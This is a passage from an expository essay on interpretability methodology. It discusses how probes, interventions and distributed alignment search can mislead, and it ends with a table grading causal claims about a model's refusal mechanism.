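In another test, Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy collapsed on sentences with a different set. The map had apparently memorised facts about particular names instead of finding a general variable. Testing on a different kind of input can therefore expose some false alignments, although the maps in the main experiments did well on held-out examples of the same kind as their training data.

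Using only linear maps doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. More expressive maps increase the risk. In one test, they made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. But a false alignment doesn't prove that the real variable is absent, because the model might store it non-linearly.

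*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) responds to these problems with several checks. It restricts the map to a linear subspace, compares the result with random subspaces and reports only the improvement over what a non-mechanistic patch would achieve. It also tests the subspace on other types of problem, where a map that merely fitted its training examples would not be expected to work. These checks make a false alignment less likely but don't show that the alignment is the only correct one.

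### What probes find and what the output uses

Interventions are most useful where a probe suggests a plausible but wrong mechanism. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. Given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$ counted from zero, the answer is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

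For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, dividing 255 by 16 gives about 15.9, which rounds down to 15, and the remainder after dividing 15 by 16 is 15. Three transformers with different random seeds averaged 99.83 per cent accuracy on combinations of number and base that they hadn't seen in training.

Given the formula, a network might compute $B^D$ first, then $N/B^D$. Linear probes recovered both quantities from the activations at the token for $D$, with an $R^2$ of 1.00 for $B^D$ and 0.96 for $N/B^D$. They also recovered much of this information from untrained networks, though training improved the fit. Taken alone, the probe results suggest that the network works through the formula at this token and passes the result to the output.

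Darade and Thorat tested this by replacing what the output positions read from the token for $D$ with what they would have read in another problem, leaving the rest of the computation alone. When the other problem differed only in $N$ or only in $B$, no answer changed. When it differed only in $D$, the network gave the other problem's answer 99.84 per cent of the time. The output positions were therefore reading only $D$ from this token, since changing $B$ should have affected the answer if they had been reading $B^D$ or $N/B^D$.

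A further search found that about a fifth of the connections between token positions were enough for 93.4 per cent accuracy. These connections carried $N$, $B$ and $D$ to the output along mostly separate routes. So the information that determined the answer stayed separate until late, even though probes could detect combinations of it much earlier. Darade and Thorat don't explain the final step, and the network may still calculate quotients at the output positions.

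This network is not minimal, because the token for $D$ holds information that the output doesn't read from it. In a minimal sufficient representation, every distinction would affect some forecast. Even then, a probe could mislead by finding a combination of stored quantities that no later layer computes. For example, if a network stored language and formality separately, a flexible probe could decode whether the two agree, even if nothing in the network depended on their agreement.

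The opposite mistake is to mislabel a variable that does control the output. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper, used distributed alignment search on three language models judging whether arithmetic statements were correct. It found a subspace that could steer wrong judgements toward right ones, which looked like a representation of arithmetic truth. On new examples, a probe on this subspace predicted the model's judgements perfectly but predicted whether the statements were correct no better than chance.

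A switch for the answer "correct" would behave this way. A researcher who knows the right answer can use the switch to fix a mistake, but the switch contains no knowledge of arithmetic. When the models reasoned step by step, their answers improved because the computation bypassed this subspace.

A probe could have matched the model's score by copying its judgement, so given the chance result, the model itself was probably close to chance on the test examples. The experiment therefore shows that the subspace follows the judgement when the model doesn't know the answer. Either way, the intervention established that the subspace controls the judgement, but not that it represents a fact about numbers.

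### A small component with a large effect

An intervention can also show that a small part of an activation matters more than its size suggests. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, studies the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. For every token in the vocabulary, the paper calculates a direction in the activations that measures how much a small change would raise that token's score, now or later in the text. It averages this effect over a thousand prompts so that each direction reflects a general readiness to mention something, not its role in one sentence.

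They then split the activation vector for a concept in Claude Sonnet 4.5 into the closest approximation that 16 of these directions could give and the remainder. The approximation accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance.

To compare the two parts, they asked the model to think of, say, a sport and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped one part of the vector for its chosen sport with the same part of another sport's vector. They counted a swap as successful if the new sport was among the model's five most likely answers. Swapping the small part succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, and swapping the remainder in 5 per cent. Swapping the directions for the two words themselves succeeded in 88 per cent.

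A follow-up intervention explained the remaining 5 per cent. The researchers repeated the swap while holding the activations along the relevant word directions at their original values, and the remainder then had no effect. In the earlier trials, later layers had apparently used the remainder to re-create the new concept along the word directions, which changed the answer.

This comparison favours the small part in two ways. The researchers chose its directions for their effect on the model's words, so we should expect them to influence which word it outputs. They also scaled all the swaps to the same size, although the small part of a concept vector is normally about a quarter as long as the remainder. The 59 and 5 per cent therefore compare how effective the two kinds of direction are at equal strength, not how much each contributes in normal use. The remainder may also matter for other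 tasks. With the word-related part suppressed, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it had difficulty with more complex reasoning.

Even so, a method that compressed these activations by preserving variance could discard the part that controls the answer, which a method that preserved predictive information would have to keep. Whether compression hides causes therefore depends on what it is designed to preserve.

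### Equivalent explanations

If many explanations fit a network, one response is to treat some of them as the same. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They use this definition to test whether two models work in the same way, without first explaining how either works.

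The test makes variants of each model by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model, after allowing for linear transformations. If the two models implement the same interpretation, neither should be consistently closer, which gives a score near 1. The score is near 0 if each model is always closer to its own variants.

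Sun and Toneva first tried this on models that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 models for each. Models with the same procedure scored high. The average score was 0.43 between models with different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting models.

They also tested language models on sentences like those about Mary and John. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one that works in the same way.

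The method depends on knowing which components can change without affecting the interpretation. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took this from published circuits, but the exclusive-or experiment shows that a network can have many circuits that work equally well. Using linear transformations also builds in an assumption about how models store information. A group of equivalent interpretations is easier to defend than a single one, but which interpretations belong to the group still depends on these choices.

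*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* considers whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. A researcher who only wants to predict or control a network might likewise accept several explanations, as long as they make the same predictions in every case that matters. The two accounts of the network with equal inputs make the same predictions on all its training data, but different predictions when the inputs differ.

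### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state three things before making a causal claim about a network: the exact quantity they want to know, the interventions they could use to measure it, and the explanations that those interventions couldn't tell apart. They compare this to testing two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised. A magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, a claim about a network can be no more specific than the available interventions allow.

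The table applies this to a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. The first three rows follow Joshi and colleagues' example, and the last row extends it to choosing between explanations.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal is decodable from this layer | A probe predicts refusal on new prompts | Whether the model uses the information |
| Changing these activations changes how often the model refuses | Interventions on a range of prompts | Whether other mechanisms matter, and what happens on new kinds of prompt |
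| This change would have made the model refuse this prompt | A rerun of the same prompt with the change | Whether the same change works on other prompts |
| This is the model's refusal mechanism | Interventions that rule out the rival explanations | Rivals that nobody has considered |

The third kind of claim is unusually easy to test in a network because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with different activations, whereas a doctor can't go back and treat the same patient differently. Claims about what would have happened if a concept had been different are much harder to test. To find out what the model would have done had it judged a request harmless, for example, a researcher must know which change to the activations alters that judgement and nothing else.

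Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a similar scale of six levels. A probe may be enough to support claims at the low end, that the activations contain a feature. Claims at the high end, about how the network arrives at its output, require interventions. Méloux and colleagues propose treating explanations as statistical estimates, with stated uncertainty and explicit alternatives. At a minimum, they suggest comparing every result with the same analysis of a network with random weights. When they applied this test to probes, it eliminated some false findings and substantially reduced the remaining effects. They consider it a very low bar, because a result can pass the test and still be one of many explanations that fit the trained network.
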